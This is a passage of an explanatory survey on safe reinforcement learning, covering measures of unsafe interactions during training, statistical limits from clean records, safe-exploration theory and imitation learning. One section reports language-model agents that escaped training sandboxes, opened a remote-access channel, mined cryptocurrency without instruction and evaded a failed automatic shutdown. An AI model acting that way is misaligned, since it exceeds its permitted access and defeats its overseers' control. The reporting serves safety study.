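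Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that the cost rate does not reflect how unsafe interactions are distributed over time. They compare two paths with similar total costs near a forbidden zone. One path spends eight steps in a row inside the zone, while the other never spends more than three. They consider the long stay more harmful and less informative, because short visits show the learner where the edge of the zone is.

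Their measure is called expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. For each episode, it takes the longest unbroken run of unsafe interactions and divides it by the length of the episode. It then keeps the highest value from each batch of episodes and averages these values over the batches:

EMCC = average over batches of [ max over episodes ( longest unsafe run / episode length ) ]

Eckel and colleagues calculate this separately for each third of training, so that early danger is still visible when the end of training is safe. In their experiments, they average only the worst 10% of batches.

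In the hardest version of the paper's own test task, CPO and a more risk-averse method called WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, however, CPO had an EMCC of 0.20 and WCSAC had one of 0.50, which correspond to 10 and 25 unsafe steps in a row in a 50-step episode. CPO's final policy was nevertheless less safe, with an average cost of 8.28, above the limit of 5, compared with 0.01 for WCSAC's.

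The comparison uses three seeds, and the two methods' batches differ in size. CPO collected ten episodes per batch and WCSAC only one, and the highest of ten values tends to be larger than a single value. CPO's lower score is more notable because this difference puts it at a disadvantage. The difference in batch size may also partly explain a result that Eckel and colleagues emphasise. In a task from another benchmark, TRPO-Lagrangian had about half the cost rate of an off-policy method (0.17 against 0.33) but a much higher EMCC in the last third of training (0.58 against 0.21).

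Dividing by episode length can also give a higher score to a robot with far fewer unsafe interactions. A robot that falls over after 10 interactions, 8 of them unsafe in a row, scores 0.8, while one that spends 300 of 1,000 interactions in a dangerous state scores at most 0.3.

Whether one long run of unsafe interactions is worse than many short ones depends on the kind of harm. An overheating motor gets more dangerous the longer it stays hot, so the length of the run matters. Ten separate collisions are probably worse than one contact that lasts for ten interactions, so the number of incidents is the better measure for collisions.

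### Fast learning and violations in CRAX

*CRAX*, a benchmark from June 2026, tracks violations throughout training on a much larger scale. It simulates thousands of robots in parallel on a graphics processor. It has eight tasks with three levels of difficulty, and each run lasts 500 million interactions. The budget is again 25 per episode, and the main comparison uses ten seeds.

The benchmark measures both how early a method learns and how far it exceeds the budget on the way. Let R(t) and C(t) be the return and cost per episode after t interactions, T the length of the run, and R* the best final return of any constrained method on the task. Then

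reward efficiency = (1 / (R* · T)) · ∫₀ᵀ R(t) dt

cumulative violation = (1 / (B · T)) · ∫₀ᵀ [ C(t) − B ]₊ dt

Reward efficiency is the area under the learning curve, scaled so that a method that reaches the best return early scores close to 1. Cumulative violation is the excess over the budget, averaged over training and divided by the budget.

With this second measure, a low-cost phase of training can't offset a high-cost one. However, CRAX logs costs only once per million interactions. If C(t) is an average over many episodes, costs that alternate between 0 and 50 from one episode to the next still offset each other. The measure is also a rate, so if two runs have the same value and one is twice as long, the longer run has twice the total excess.

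CRAX reports both measures for four methods on the easiest level: PPO-Lagrangian; PPO-PID, which adjusts the penalty more smoothly; P3O, which raises the penalty while the cost is over the budget; and FOCOPS, which limits how far each update can move the policy. P3O had the highest average reward efficiency at 0.59, against 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for PPO-PID, but it also had the highest cumulative violation on all but one task.

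The clearest case is Humanoid Velocity, in which a two-legged robot has to move forward without breaking a speed limit.

| Method | Over budget during training | Final cost | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | yes | 19.3 | 1,626 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | yes | 12.0 | 2,443 |
| PPO-PID | yes | 14.3 | 2,416 |
| FOCOPS | no | 3.1 | 228 |

All four final policies meet the budget, so all would pass a safety test at the end of training. During training, however, three of the four methods exceeded the budget, and P3O's average excess per episode was larger than the budget itself. Episodes in this task last at most 2,000 interactions, so the run contains at least 250,000 episodes, and P3O's excess adds up to more than 6 million units of cost. FOCOPS stayed within the budget, but its robot barely learned to move, which makes it easy to stay under the speed limit.

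An algorithm can commit fewer violations without learning more slowly. PPO-PID learned about as fast as PPO-Lagrangian on average, but it violated the budget less on every task where either algorithm violated it.

No method ever exceeded the budget on two of the walking tasks, but these zeros don't show that a method is good at avoiding violations, because PPO also ended within the budget there while ignoring costs. On two navigation tasks, every method had noticeable violations. CRAX attributes these to the learner having to discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it.

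A small difference in average cost can decide whether a final policy counts as safe. CRAX counts a policy as safe if its average cost is below 25. On the easiest version of the Point Goal task, PPO-Lagrangian passes with 24.9, P3O fails with 25.2, and PPO fails with 100.4.

*CRAX* also shows how unreliable a few training runs can be. With two seeds, the 95% confidence interval around an average final score extends about 90% of the average in each direction. This falls to 40% with three seeds, the number Safety Gym used, and 22% with five. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 did, because the first three runs happened to agree. These intervals are for final returns and costs, and the benchmark gives none for violations during training. Someone who trains one real robot gets a single run, which may go much worse than the average.

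The benchmark also tests two ways to prepare a learner for the hardest level. The first is a curriculum, in which the learner trains on the easier levels first. This improved results on three of the four tasks, although on one of those three it didn't help PPO-PID. The second is transfer, in which PPO trains on the hardest level without any constraint and a constrained method then takes over its policy. Transfer helped on only one task. On a reaching task with a robot arm, every method except FOCOPS ended over the budget after transfer.

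Even where transfer improves the final policy, the first half of training involves as many unsafe interactions as unconstrained learning does. After a full training run on the hardest version of the reaching task, unconstrained PPO had an average cost of 105.6 per episode, more than four times the budget. This kind of transfer therefore makes sense only if the first half of training takes place in a simulator.

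### When the count matters

Unsafe interactions in a sealed simulator harm nobody, so their number doesn't matter in itself. The full CRAX evaluation took trillions of interactions but required only two weeks of computing on one graphics processor. A team that trains this way can concentrate on the final policy.

Sometimes a simple barrier has nearly the same effect as a simulator. OpenAI describes a factory robot arm that flails at random when it starts to learn and could hit someone. A fence around the arm, or a switch that stops it when a person comes close, prevents this. The arm may still damage itself or its surroundings, so counting unsafe interactions is still useful for estimating repairs. OpenAI doubts that such measures will always be possible for systems that work under a wider range of conditions.

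The number of unsafe interactions matters most when harm is irreversible, when the learner's actions affect real people, or when it acts on a live system that others depend on, such as a power grid. If each bent latch costs a known amount to replace, the owner can add the expected replacement costs to the training budget. The owner can't account for injuries this way, so they need a limit on the total number of unsafe interactions.

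A budget per episode does not limit the total harm. With a budget of 0.01 bent latches per episode, a million episodes may bend 10,000 latches without violating the constraint. It is safer to start from the largest acceptable total and divide it by the number of planned episodes, including those in tuning runs. If the owner can accept 20 bent latches and expects 100,000 episodes, the budget has to be 0.0002 bent latches per episode.

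Different kinds of harm need separate counts or weights. Safety Gym's environments provide a separate cost signal for each kind of hazard, but the experiments merged these signals into one. A single total is adequate for comparing algorithms, but on a real site it could hide one serious injury among a thousand scratches.

### What a clean record proves

A learner may get through training or a test without a single unsafe event. How much this proves depends on the number of episodes. Suppose every episode has the same probability p of an unsafe event, and the episodes are independent. The probability that n episodes all pass without one is

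(1 − p)ⁿ

This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n episodes without an unsafe event, its true rate of unsafe events is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. At any higher rate, at least one event would have occurred more than 95% of the time. After 300 episodes without an event, the rate could still be 1%. After 1,000, it could be 0.3%, which would mean 30 unsafe events a year for a robot that completes 10,000 episodes a year. To show that a system causes fewer than one accident per million episodes, a tester needs about 3 million episodes without an accident. If one event occurs in n episodes, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n.

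The limit applies to the final policy only if the clean episodes come from that policy. A clean training run limits only the average rate across all the policies used during training, and the final policy may be riskier than that average. For example, a robot arm that has just learned to open one latch may start working on a second, which it can break in new ways.

A thousand episodes in an empty warehouse prove little about a warehouse with people in it. Episodes that all share a lucky circumstance, such as dry floors, are not independent evidence. If the monitoring system catches only half of all unsafe events, a record showing none rules out only rates above 6/n.

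### Unsafe acts by language-model agents in training

Language-model agents often train in sandboxes, closed-off computing environments where they can run programs and use tools. The number of unsafe acts in a sandbox matters little as long as the sandbox contains their effects. In 2025 and 2026, developers reported training runs in which sandboxes failed to contain the agents' actions.

*Let It Flow* (2025), the developers' report on an agent called ROME, describes unauthorised acts during reinforcement learning that went beyond the intended sandbox. In one case, the agent opened a remote-access channel from the company's cloud to an outside computer. It also used some of the developers' processors to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had instructed it to do either. The developers first learned of the problem from the company's security monitoring, not from the training curves.

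Every measure above counts only what the cost signal marks, so a harmful act that the designers didn't foresee adds nothing to the cost rate or to any sum of excesses. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a badly designed cost function can produce an unsafe agent. They answer that developers can learn cost functions from human feedback, as they do with rewards, and that a rule such as not hitting people carries over from one task to the next. An agent with access to a computer network can cause many more kinds of harm, so developers also need independent monitoring to catch acts that the cost function misses.

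In a second case, an internal research model at OpenAI escaped from a restricted training environment on September 20, 2026, through a gap in its network filtering, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) specifies that the training was reinforcement learning. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent ran for two and a half hours, while Forkast counts that time from the alert. A tally of incidents would count the escape as one event and omit its duration, which only a measure of consecutive unsafe interactions would capture.

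OpenAI then paused training for the second time. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had upgraded its security after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and that the upgrades were insufficient. The Hugging Face attack took place during an evaluation, so it doesn't belong in a count of harm from training.

Training incidents aren't always easy to separate from evaluation incidents, because the same infrastructure can serve both purposes. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the sandboxes in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and evaluates its agents. It discusses agents that compromise their tasks or disrupt the environments they run in, and access controls meant to reduce these risks. To count training incidents separately, a developer would have to record whether the agent was being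 trained or evaluated when each incident occurred.

The ROME and OpenAI cases show that such acts happen during training, but two cases are not enough to estimate how often. For that, we would need to know how many episodes there were in all comparable training runs, including runs without incidents, and roughly how many unsafe acts went unnoticed or unpublished.

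## When learning without violations is possible

The owner of a live system may want no violations at all during training. This requires some knowledge about safety before the first trial, such as a policy that already stays within the safety limits, or a rule for judging an untried action by the results of tried ones. Without such knowledge, a learner can rule out violations only by never trying anything new.

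### An untried lever

Suppose the latch has a lever on its side that nobody has ever pulled. The robot arm can already open the latch slowly with its five moves. On some latches of this make, the lever opens the latch immediately, and on others it breaks the mechanism permanently. The two kinds look and behave alike until someone pulls the lever.

Let q be the probability that the arm pulls the lever at some point in training if it has seen only slow openings until then. This probability is the same for both kinds of latch, because the arm has the same evidence in both cases. The arm therefore breaks a bad latch with probability q, and with probability 1 − q it never discovers the fast method on a good one. An owner who limits the risk of breakage to 1% must accept at least a 99% chance that the arm never uses a good lever. A better algorithm doesn't help, because slow openings give it no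 evidence about which kind of latch it has.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) describes a more extreme version called the "Heaven or Hell problem". One action has unlimited positive reward and the other has unlimited negative reward, so a learner that can't tell them apart can only guess.

*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) gives a general form of the argument. In each round, the learner picks an action a, which is safe if f(a) ≤ 0. It doesn't know f, but it knows a set of candidate functions that includes f. After each round, it gets a noisy measurement of f at the action it took. It also starts with some actions that are safe under every candidate. To stay safe, it can take only actions that are safe under every candidate that still fits the data.

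This rule can trap the learner in a set of actions P with three properties:

- every action in P is safe;
- even exact measurements of f throughout P leave at least one candidate under which any given action outside P is unsafe;
- every action in P is worse than the best safe action by at least c.

Any learner that guarantees safety in every round then has

Regret(T) ≥ c · T

after T rounds. With c = 0.1, it loses at least 100 units of reward in 1,000 rounds and 10,000 in 100,000 rounds. The regret of an ordinary learner grows more and more slowly, but this learner's regret never slows down. For the lever, P contains only the slow method.

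A small difference in what the learner knows at the start can determine whether the trap exists. Suppose an action sets the power of several motors, and f is an unknown weighted sum of the settings. If the only action known to be safe is to leave all motors off, the sum is zero whatever the weights, so the learner gets no information from measuring it and can never switch anything on. If all settings up to some small size b are known to be safe, the learner can run the motors gently and estimate the weights from the measurements. Sridharan and Yoo's method picks a promising setting, scales it down until it is safe under all sets of weights still consistent with the measurements, and measures there. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of motors, its regret grows only like √T/b.

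The trap also disappears if only the sum of the constraint values over all rounds has to stay small. The learner can then try any action that is safe according to at least one remaining candidate, and correct itself when the measurements don't match that candidate's predictions.

### Starting from a safe baseline policy

Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, also consider it impossible for a learner that starts with no information to avoid all violations. They assume, as much of the theory does, a safe baseline policy whose expected cost is below the allowed limit by a known amount, called the slack. The learner can use this slack to experiment.

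One way to do this is to choose at random, at the start of each episode, between the baseline and a new policy. Let B be the budget, b₀ the baseline's expected cost, and w the highest expected cost that the new policy could have, given the data so far. If w is above B, the learner uses the baseline with probability

λ = (w − B) / (w − b₀)

Suppose the budget is 25, the baseline costs 15 and the new policy might cost as much as 65. Then λ is 0.8, and the expected cost is at most 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 65 = 25. If the baseline costs 24 instead, the learner can use the new policy in only 2.4% of episodes, so it learns much more slowly. As data accumulate, w usually falls and the new policy runs more often.

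Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use this rule and prove that, with high probability, every policy the learner runs keeps its expected cost within the budget. This expectation averages over the random choice of policy, so an episode that uses the untested policy can still go far over the budget.

An owner who wants no bent latches has to set the budget to zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that only a zero budget expresses the requirement never to enter an unsafe state, and that any positive budget encodes an arbitrary idea of acceptable risk. The amount of violation that learners needed to make progress also varied widely between tasks, from about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks to well below 1 on tasks with a speed limit. But with a budget of zero, no policy has any slack, because costs can't be negative, so guarantees that rely on slack don't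 cover this case. The rule then gives λ = 1 for any policy that might have a positive cost, and the learner never leaves the baseline.

When Li and colleagues' learner is given a safe policy but not its expected cost, it runs the policy to estimate that cost and stops once the average is clearly below the budget. If each episode's cost is 0 or 1, the policy's expected cost is 0.1 below the budget, and training lasts 100,000 episodes, their bound for this phase is about 12,700 episodes at 95% confidence. Halving the gap between the expected cost and the budget quadruples the number of episodes.

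Huang and colleagues suggest that a baseline could come from a verified system already in use, from imitating experts, or from policy gradient training that lowers the cost until it meets the budget. Policy gradient training can itself cause violations, so it would have to take place in a simulator. For driving, Li and colleagues propose a cautious rule-based controller with strict speed limits. Any baseline's measured cost is valid only for the conditions in which it was measured.

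### Smoothness and permission to abstain

Liaw and Plaut study a learner that already has a policy that works well on familiar inputs. For each new input, it either runs the policy or abstains and receives a reward of zero. Running the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. This rules out the mixing method, which needs an upper limit on how bad an episode can be.

They replace that limit with smoothness. For any two inputs x and x′, the rewards for committing satisfy

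|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs and L is a fixed number. If committing earns 0.6 at one input and L is 0.2, it can't lose anything at inputs less than 3 units away. Success at one input therefore shows that nearby inputs are safe too.

Their algorithm commits only within a trusted region around familiar inputs, and only where the evidence doesn't already show that committing does harm. It can still make mistakes inside the region, but smoothness limits their size. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the algorithm's average regret per round tends to zero. The regret bound grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so the bound is useful for a few sensor readings but not for a camera image.

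Liaw and Plaut also prove that caution is necessary, because for some input distributions, any learner that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Many standard algorithms do something similar by trying every option once at the start.

Caution can't help if every input is far from the familiar ones. Suppose a task lasts 1,000 rounds, every input is 1,000 units away, and L is 1. Committing might earn 1 every time or lose 999 every time, and both are consistent with a reward of 1 at the familiar input. If the two cases are equally likely, a learner's expected regret is at least 499.5 if it ever commits and 500 if it never does.

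Smoothness is hard to verify by testing, because the reward could drop suddenly between the points tested. Physical knowledge is a better basis for assuming smoothness. For example, an engineer can often say how fast a tank of water can heat up. But for a robot near the top of a staircase, a centimetre can separate a safe position from a fall, so no useful value of L exists.

A planner can check whether abstaining is safe by asking what would happen if the system stopped at the worst possible moment. A warehouse robot can usually stop safely, but a car in the fast lane can't. Abstaining also gives the learner no information about what would have happened if it had acted, so a system that abstains too readily stops improving.

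### A known model or a supervisor

If the designers know exactly which actions are unsafe in which states, the learner doesn't have to discover anything about safety. Often they know only the form of the rules. Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study a system whose position x changes according to

x′ = a·x + b·u + noise

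where u is the control that the learner chooses. The learner doesn't know a and b but starts with some information about them. At every step, it has to keep the expected next position within fixed limits. The position could be the temperature of a room and the control the power of the heating.

Suppose a is known to lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and b between 0.8 and 1.2. The current position is 5, and the expected next position must not exceed 10. With a positive control u, the expected next position could be as high as 1.1 × 5 + 1.2u, so the learner can safely use any u up to 3.75. If a and b were both known to be 1, the limit would be 5. As the learner estimates a and b more precisely, it can use more of the safe range.

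Schiffer and Janson prove that if the noise is spread widely enough, a learner can satisfy the constraint throughout with high probability and still have regret of about √T, the same rate as without a constraint. For a broader class of noise, the proven rate is T^(2/3), which is ten times as much after a million steps, ignoring constants. They attribute the better rate to "free exploration". A learner that always sets u = −K·x can estimate only a − bK, not a and b separately. Near the limits, the constraint forces it to depart from this rule, and those departures provide the missing information.

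The proofs cover only one-dimensional systems, although Schiffer and Janson expect the main lessons to carry over to higher dimensions. A planner can test such a model by comparing its predictions with recorded data, but data from safe operation can't confirm that the same formula holds near dangerous conditions.

A supervisor can supply the knowledge the learner lacks. In the lever example, one question to the manufacturer is enough. Liaw and Plaut review several proofs that learners can achieve low regret with a limited number of questions, even when mistakes are irreversible. They object that giving every deployed system a human supervisor may be impractical. The learner also has to recognise when to ask and receive the answer before it must act. A planner can check both by inserting dangerous cases into a simulated run, then recording how many prompt the learner to ask and how long the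 supervisor takes to answer.

### What a strictly safe final policy costs

A planner may also want to know how much extra data it takes to be sure that the finished policy is safe. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) compares the data needed under two requirements. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy may fall short of the best return by up to ε and exceed the safety limit by up to ε. Under strict feasibility, it may still fall short of the best return by up to ε but may not exceed the safety limit.

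With S states, A actions and a discount factor γ, the number of samples needed is about

relaxed: S·A / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

strict: S·A / ((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²)

apart from logarithms. Here ζ is the safety margin, the distance between the budget and the expected cost of the safest available policy. The relaxed figure is the same as for a task with no constraint. The strict figure is larger by a factor of

1 / ((1 − γ)²ζ²)

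With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 10, the factor is 100. Halving the margin to 5 raises it to 400. The largest possible margin with this γ is 100, where strictness requires no extra data. Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid this dependence on the margin.

The factor arises because strict feasibility requires more precise cost estimates. A learner can only estimate costs, so to be sure of meeting the budget it has to aim for a slightly lower one, B − Δ. It can meet the lower budget by using the safest policy in a fraction Δ/ζ of episodes and the best policy in the rest. This gives up at most a fraction Δ/ζ of the highest possible return, which is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 here. To keep the loss below ε, Δ has to be less than ζ(1 − γ)ε, or 0.1ε in the example. The learner therefore has to estimate costs about ten times as precisely as under relaxed feasibility, which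 takes 100 times as much data.

These counts are queries to a simulator that can start in any state and try any action there. The factor of 100 therefore measures how many times more queries it takes to be certain about the returned policy, not how much harm occurs during learning.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) shows the same pattern for a learner that has to act in the environment itself. With episodes of H steps, relaxed feasibility takes about S·A·H³/ε² episodes and strict feasibility about S·A·H⁵/(ε²ζ²). The earlier example with ten states, four actions and 50 steps needed about 200,000 episodes to come within 10% of the highest possible return. Strict feasibility with a safety margin ζ of 5 would take about 20 million.

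This guarantee also covers only the returned policy, which is a mixture of all the policies used in training. To run it, the system picks one of them at random for each episode. The mixture meets the budget only on average, so some of its policies may far exceed the budget.

### Total violation while learning

Several results from 2026 limit total violations during learning without letting episodes under budget offset those over it. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) assumes a known baseline policy with slack d and keeps every episode's expected cost within the budget. Its algorithm first mixes small amounts of untested policies into the baseline to look for a safer one. Within about 1/(dζ) episodes, it finds a policy whose slack is at least half the safety margin ζ and uses it as the new baseline.

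With d = 0.01, ζ = 1 and a million episodes, the search contributes about 100 to the regret and the rest of training about 1,000. A method that keeps the original baseline has a regret guarantee of about 100,000. These figures leave out constants and logarithms. Zuo and Stradi prove that no algorithm with the same safety guarantee can improve on this dependence on d and ζ. A poor baseline therefore adds much less regret than earlier bounds suggested, if a safer policy exists.

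Without a baseline, violations are unavoidable, but their sum can stop growing. The algorithm in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) achieves this by aiming well below the budget while its estimates are poor and moving closer to it as they improve. The table compares this algorithm with Zuo and Stradi's and with CV-OPS, a 2025 method by Stradi and others.

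| Method | Safe baseline known | Total violation | Regret after T episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and Stradi | yes | 0 | √T/ζ + 1/(dζ) |
| CV-OPS | no | 1/ζ⁴ | √T/min(ζ, ζ²) + 1/ζ⁴ |
| Zuo and colleagues | no | nearly constant | T^(5/6) |

A learner with regret of T^(5/6) learns slowly. It needs a million times as many episodes to cut its average regret per episode to a tenth, compared with 100 times as many at a rate of √T. But its most recent policy eventually becomes both safe and nearly optimal, so nobody has to deploy a mixture of old policies. Other methods with this property allow total violations that grow almost in proportion to the number of episodes.

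A constant bound can still be very large. The proof by Zuo and colleagues allows the worst possible violation in every episode of an early phase. For five-step episodes, its formula gives a phase of about 20 million episodes, even if every unspecified constant is 1. Total violation would then stop growing near 100 million units. The algorithm must also be given the safety margin, although it doesn't need a safe policy.

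In experiments with 20 states and five actions, the algorithm's total violation levelled off while the totals for two competing algorithms kept rising. These results are encouraging for the method, but they don't test the guarantee, because the experiments used a safety gap 100,000 times smaller than the one in the theory, which was too conservative.

Li and colleagues also cover the case where nobody knows a safe policy. Their learner first searches for one, and all violations happen during this search. For ten states, four actions, five steps and a margin of 1, the search may take around 250,000 episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms, and each episode can violate the budget by up to 5. Supplying a safe baseline from elsewhere avoids the search and its violations.

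### When safe exploration costs little extra data

With a baseline, a learner may need hardly any more episodes to explore safely than to explore without the safety requirement. Huang and colleagues study *reward-free* learning, in which the learner explores without seeing any reward and must then be able to find a good policy for any reward the user chooses. At first, their method runs only the baseline and slight random variations on it. Once it can predict the baseline's cost precisely enough, it picks the policy with the most uncertain results among those whose estimated cost, plus a margin for error, stays within the budget.

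With high probability, this exploration provably causes no violations. The number of episodes it needs is within a constant factor of what the best methods without a safety constraint need.

The extra data needed can be modest because the learner can mix exploration with the baseline policy. Suppose an episode's total cost never exceeds 1 and the baseline has a slack of 0.1. The learner can then follow any policy in at least 10% of episodes and use the baseline in the rest. Even this crude approach needs at most ten times as many episodes as free exploration.

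This result is consistent with the factor of 100 for strict feasibility, because Huang and colleagues assume a safety margin that stays above some fixed value and ignore constant factors, whereas Vaswani and colleagues measure how the data requirement grows as the margin shrinks. Reward-free learning also needs a lot of data to begin with, because the learner has to explore thoroughly enough for every possible reward. Huang and colleagues' result applies when the baseline policy is well within the safety budget, while Vaswani and colleagues' result matters when even the safest policy barely meets it.

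### Finding unsafe actions by trying them

If the owner can tolerate a few accidents, the learner doesn't need a baseline. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) consider a set of actions, some of which have a fixed probability of causing damage each time they are tried. Their simplest algorithm keeps trying actions and discards each one the first time it causes damage. It never discards a safe action, and if it keeps trying all the remaining ones, it eventually finds every unsafe action.

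They call each use of an unsafe action an exposure, whether or not it causes damage. If unsafe action i causes damage with probability μᵢ, the expected number of exposures is at most

Σᵢ 1/μᵢ

If ten actions each cause damage in 1% of uses, and the learner removes each one the first time it does, they cause damage at most ten times in total. The expected number of exposures, or uses of these unsafe actions, is at most 1,000. With 100 actions in total and a learner that chooses uniformly among those that remain, finding all ten takes at most about 22,600 rounds on average. The expected number of exposures has a fixed upper limit, while regret keeps growing in such problems.

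Tolerating some damage makes the task harder. If the owner accepts actions that cause damage in up to 1% of uses, a single accident no longer proves that an action is too dangerous. The learner has to try the action repeatedly and apply a statistical test, which will sometimes lead it to discard an acceptable action. To make that error less often, the learner has to try dangerous actions more times before rejecting them.

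Castellano and colleagues extend the method to tasks with many steps, where an action may make damage inevitable long before it occurs. Longer delays lead to more exposures. They state that their approach cannot avoid unsafe events during training because the learner has no model of the environment. The approach therefore suits the latch, where each unsafe option leads to one replacement, but not a task in which a single accident could kill someone. It also finds rare hazards slowly. If an action causes damage once in a million uses, the learner may need about a million exposures to discard it and will treat it as safe until then.

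## Ways to need fewer real trials

A project that can't rule out unsafe trials can try to need fewer of them. Most practitioners first look for demonstrations or a pretrained model, because these often exist already and let the learner skip the early phase, when it makes the most mistakes. After that, they can improve the feedback, learn more from each trial, or replace real trials with recorded or simulated ones.

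### Starting from a better policy

An untrained robot arm opens a latch in one of every 1,024 attempts on average. Suppose it first imitates demonstrations recorded on similar latches, and then picks the right option with probability 0.8 at each of the five moves. Its success rate rises to 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the first success takes about 3 attempts on average. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it picks the damaging one in 6.7% of attempts instead of 25%. The expected number of bent latches before the first success falls from 256 to 0.2, because the arm makes fewer attempts and each is less likely to do damage. Each attempt also provides about 80 times as much information.

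Pretraining does the same for larger systems. A vision-language-action model is a large network trained on demonstrations of many tasks to turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) check whether such a model can already do a new task reasonably well before starting reinforcement learning. If it can't, they first record demonstrations and train the model to imitate them until it succeeds about 40% of the time.

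Demonstrations can also help after reinforcement learning has begun. In *SuperRL*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) let a language model make several attempts at each problem. If any attempt succeeds, the model learns from the rewards. If all of them fail, the rewards contain no signal, so the model trains on a written solution instead. Across five training datasets and seven test datasets, this method beat plain reinforcement learning in 24 of 35 comparisons, lost in 10 and tied in one. Half of the losses came from a training set of only 817 hard problems.Evidence from a separate dataset of questions about tables also suggests that switching to written solutions whenever every attempt fails does not reliably help. The method scored 18% there, compared with 30% for plain reinforcement learning and 39% for imitating solutions first and then using reinforcement learning.

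### Eight problems and 254,000 attempts

A pretrained language model can apparently learn from very few problems. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models on 8 to 2,048 problems in mathematics, science and graph puzzles. They used only problems that the model had solved in some but not all of 16 preliminary attempts. The table shows two models trained on eight mathematics problems.

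| Model | Updates until the training reward levelled off | Gain on MATH-500 by then | Best further gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points | 1.5 points |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points | none |

At update 302, a Qwen model with 2,048 training problems was about a point behind the one with eight, averaged over two mathematics tests. The Llama model learned its eight problems much faster but improved less on new ones, and needed at least 512 problems to generalise well. According to Rahman and colleagues it was memorising, since many of its correct answers followed from reasoning that didn't support them. (Another language model made that judgement, with a small check by people.)

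Training on fewer problems did not reduce the number of trials in these runs. Every run made 496 updates with 512 attempts each, or about 254,000 attempts, however many problems it used. With eight problems, the model attempted each one almost 32,000 times. Needing fewer problems helps a developer who is short of problems with known answers, but it would not reduce the risk if each attempt could break something.

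The difference between the families came largely from what the models had already learned. Rahman and colleagues took an untuned Llama model, trained it on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and then trained it to imitate written-out reasoning for 43,500 problems. After this, it could learn from eight problems too. Training it to imitate only the final solutions to the same problems didn't have this effect.

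### How copying errors grow

Imitation gives a learner a good start, but a policy that only imitates may do much worse over a long episode than its error rate suggests. Suppose it errs with probability ε at each step while it remains in situations the expert visited, and that after its first error it is lost and gets every remaining step wrong. It makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and then loses H − t + 1 of the H steps. The expected number of lost steps is

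Σₜ ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ · (H − t + 1) ≤ ε · H(H + 1)/2

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses this argument to explain why the loss grows with the square of the episode length. With ε = 0.1%, a 10-step task loses about 0.055 steps on average, and a 100-step task loses about 4.9, which is about 90 times as much.

The remedy is to show the learner what to do after its own mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, do this with an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

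1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task itself, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the right action.
3. The learner adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains again.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the best policy on a validation test wins.

Let ε now be the error rate on the states the learner reaches itself, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The total extra cost is then at most

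u · H · ε

With H = 100, ε = 0.1% and u = 2, DAgger's bound, uHε, is 0.2. If a mistake is easy to undo, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to the task's length, H. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as H, so the bound can again grow with the square of the length, and DAgger helps least.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off a track floating in space. The learner steered from small camera images and collected one lap of data, about 1,000 examples, per round. Copying alone didn't improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were all alike and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., the policy trained by copying alone often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from a distance and its recordings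 never showed Mario standing right in front of one.

The kart had to fall off the track to reach the states that needed labels, and on a real road those falls would be accidents. Later variants therefore change who is in control. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) describes HG-DAgger, in which the expert takes over whenever the system enters an unsafe state and hands control back once it is safe. The same paper notes that frequent switching between expert and policy makes the system oscillate and makes good corrections hard to give. In ThriftyDAgger, which *Physical AI* covers, the robot asks for help when several copies of its policy disagree or when it estimates that it is unlikely to finish the task. This takes less of the expert's time but relies on the robot to recognise danger.

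### Later results on copying

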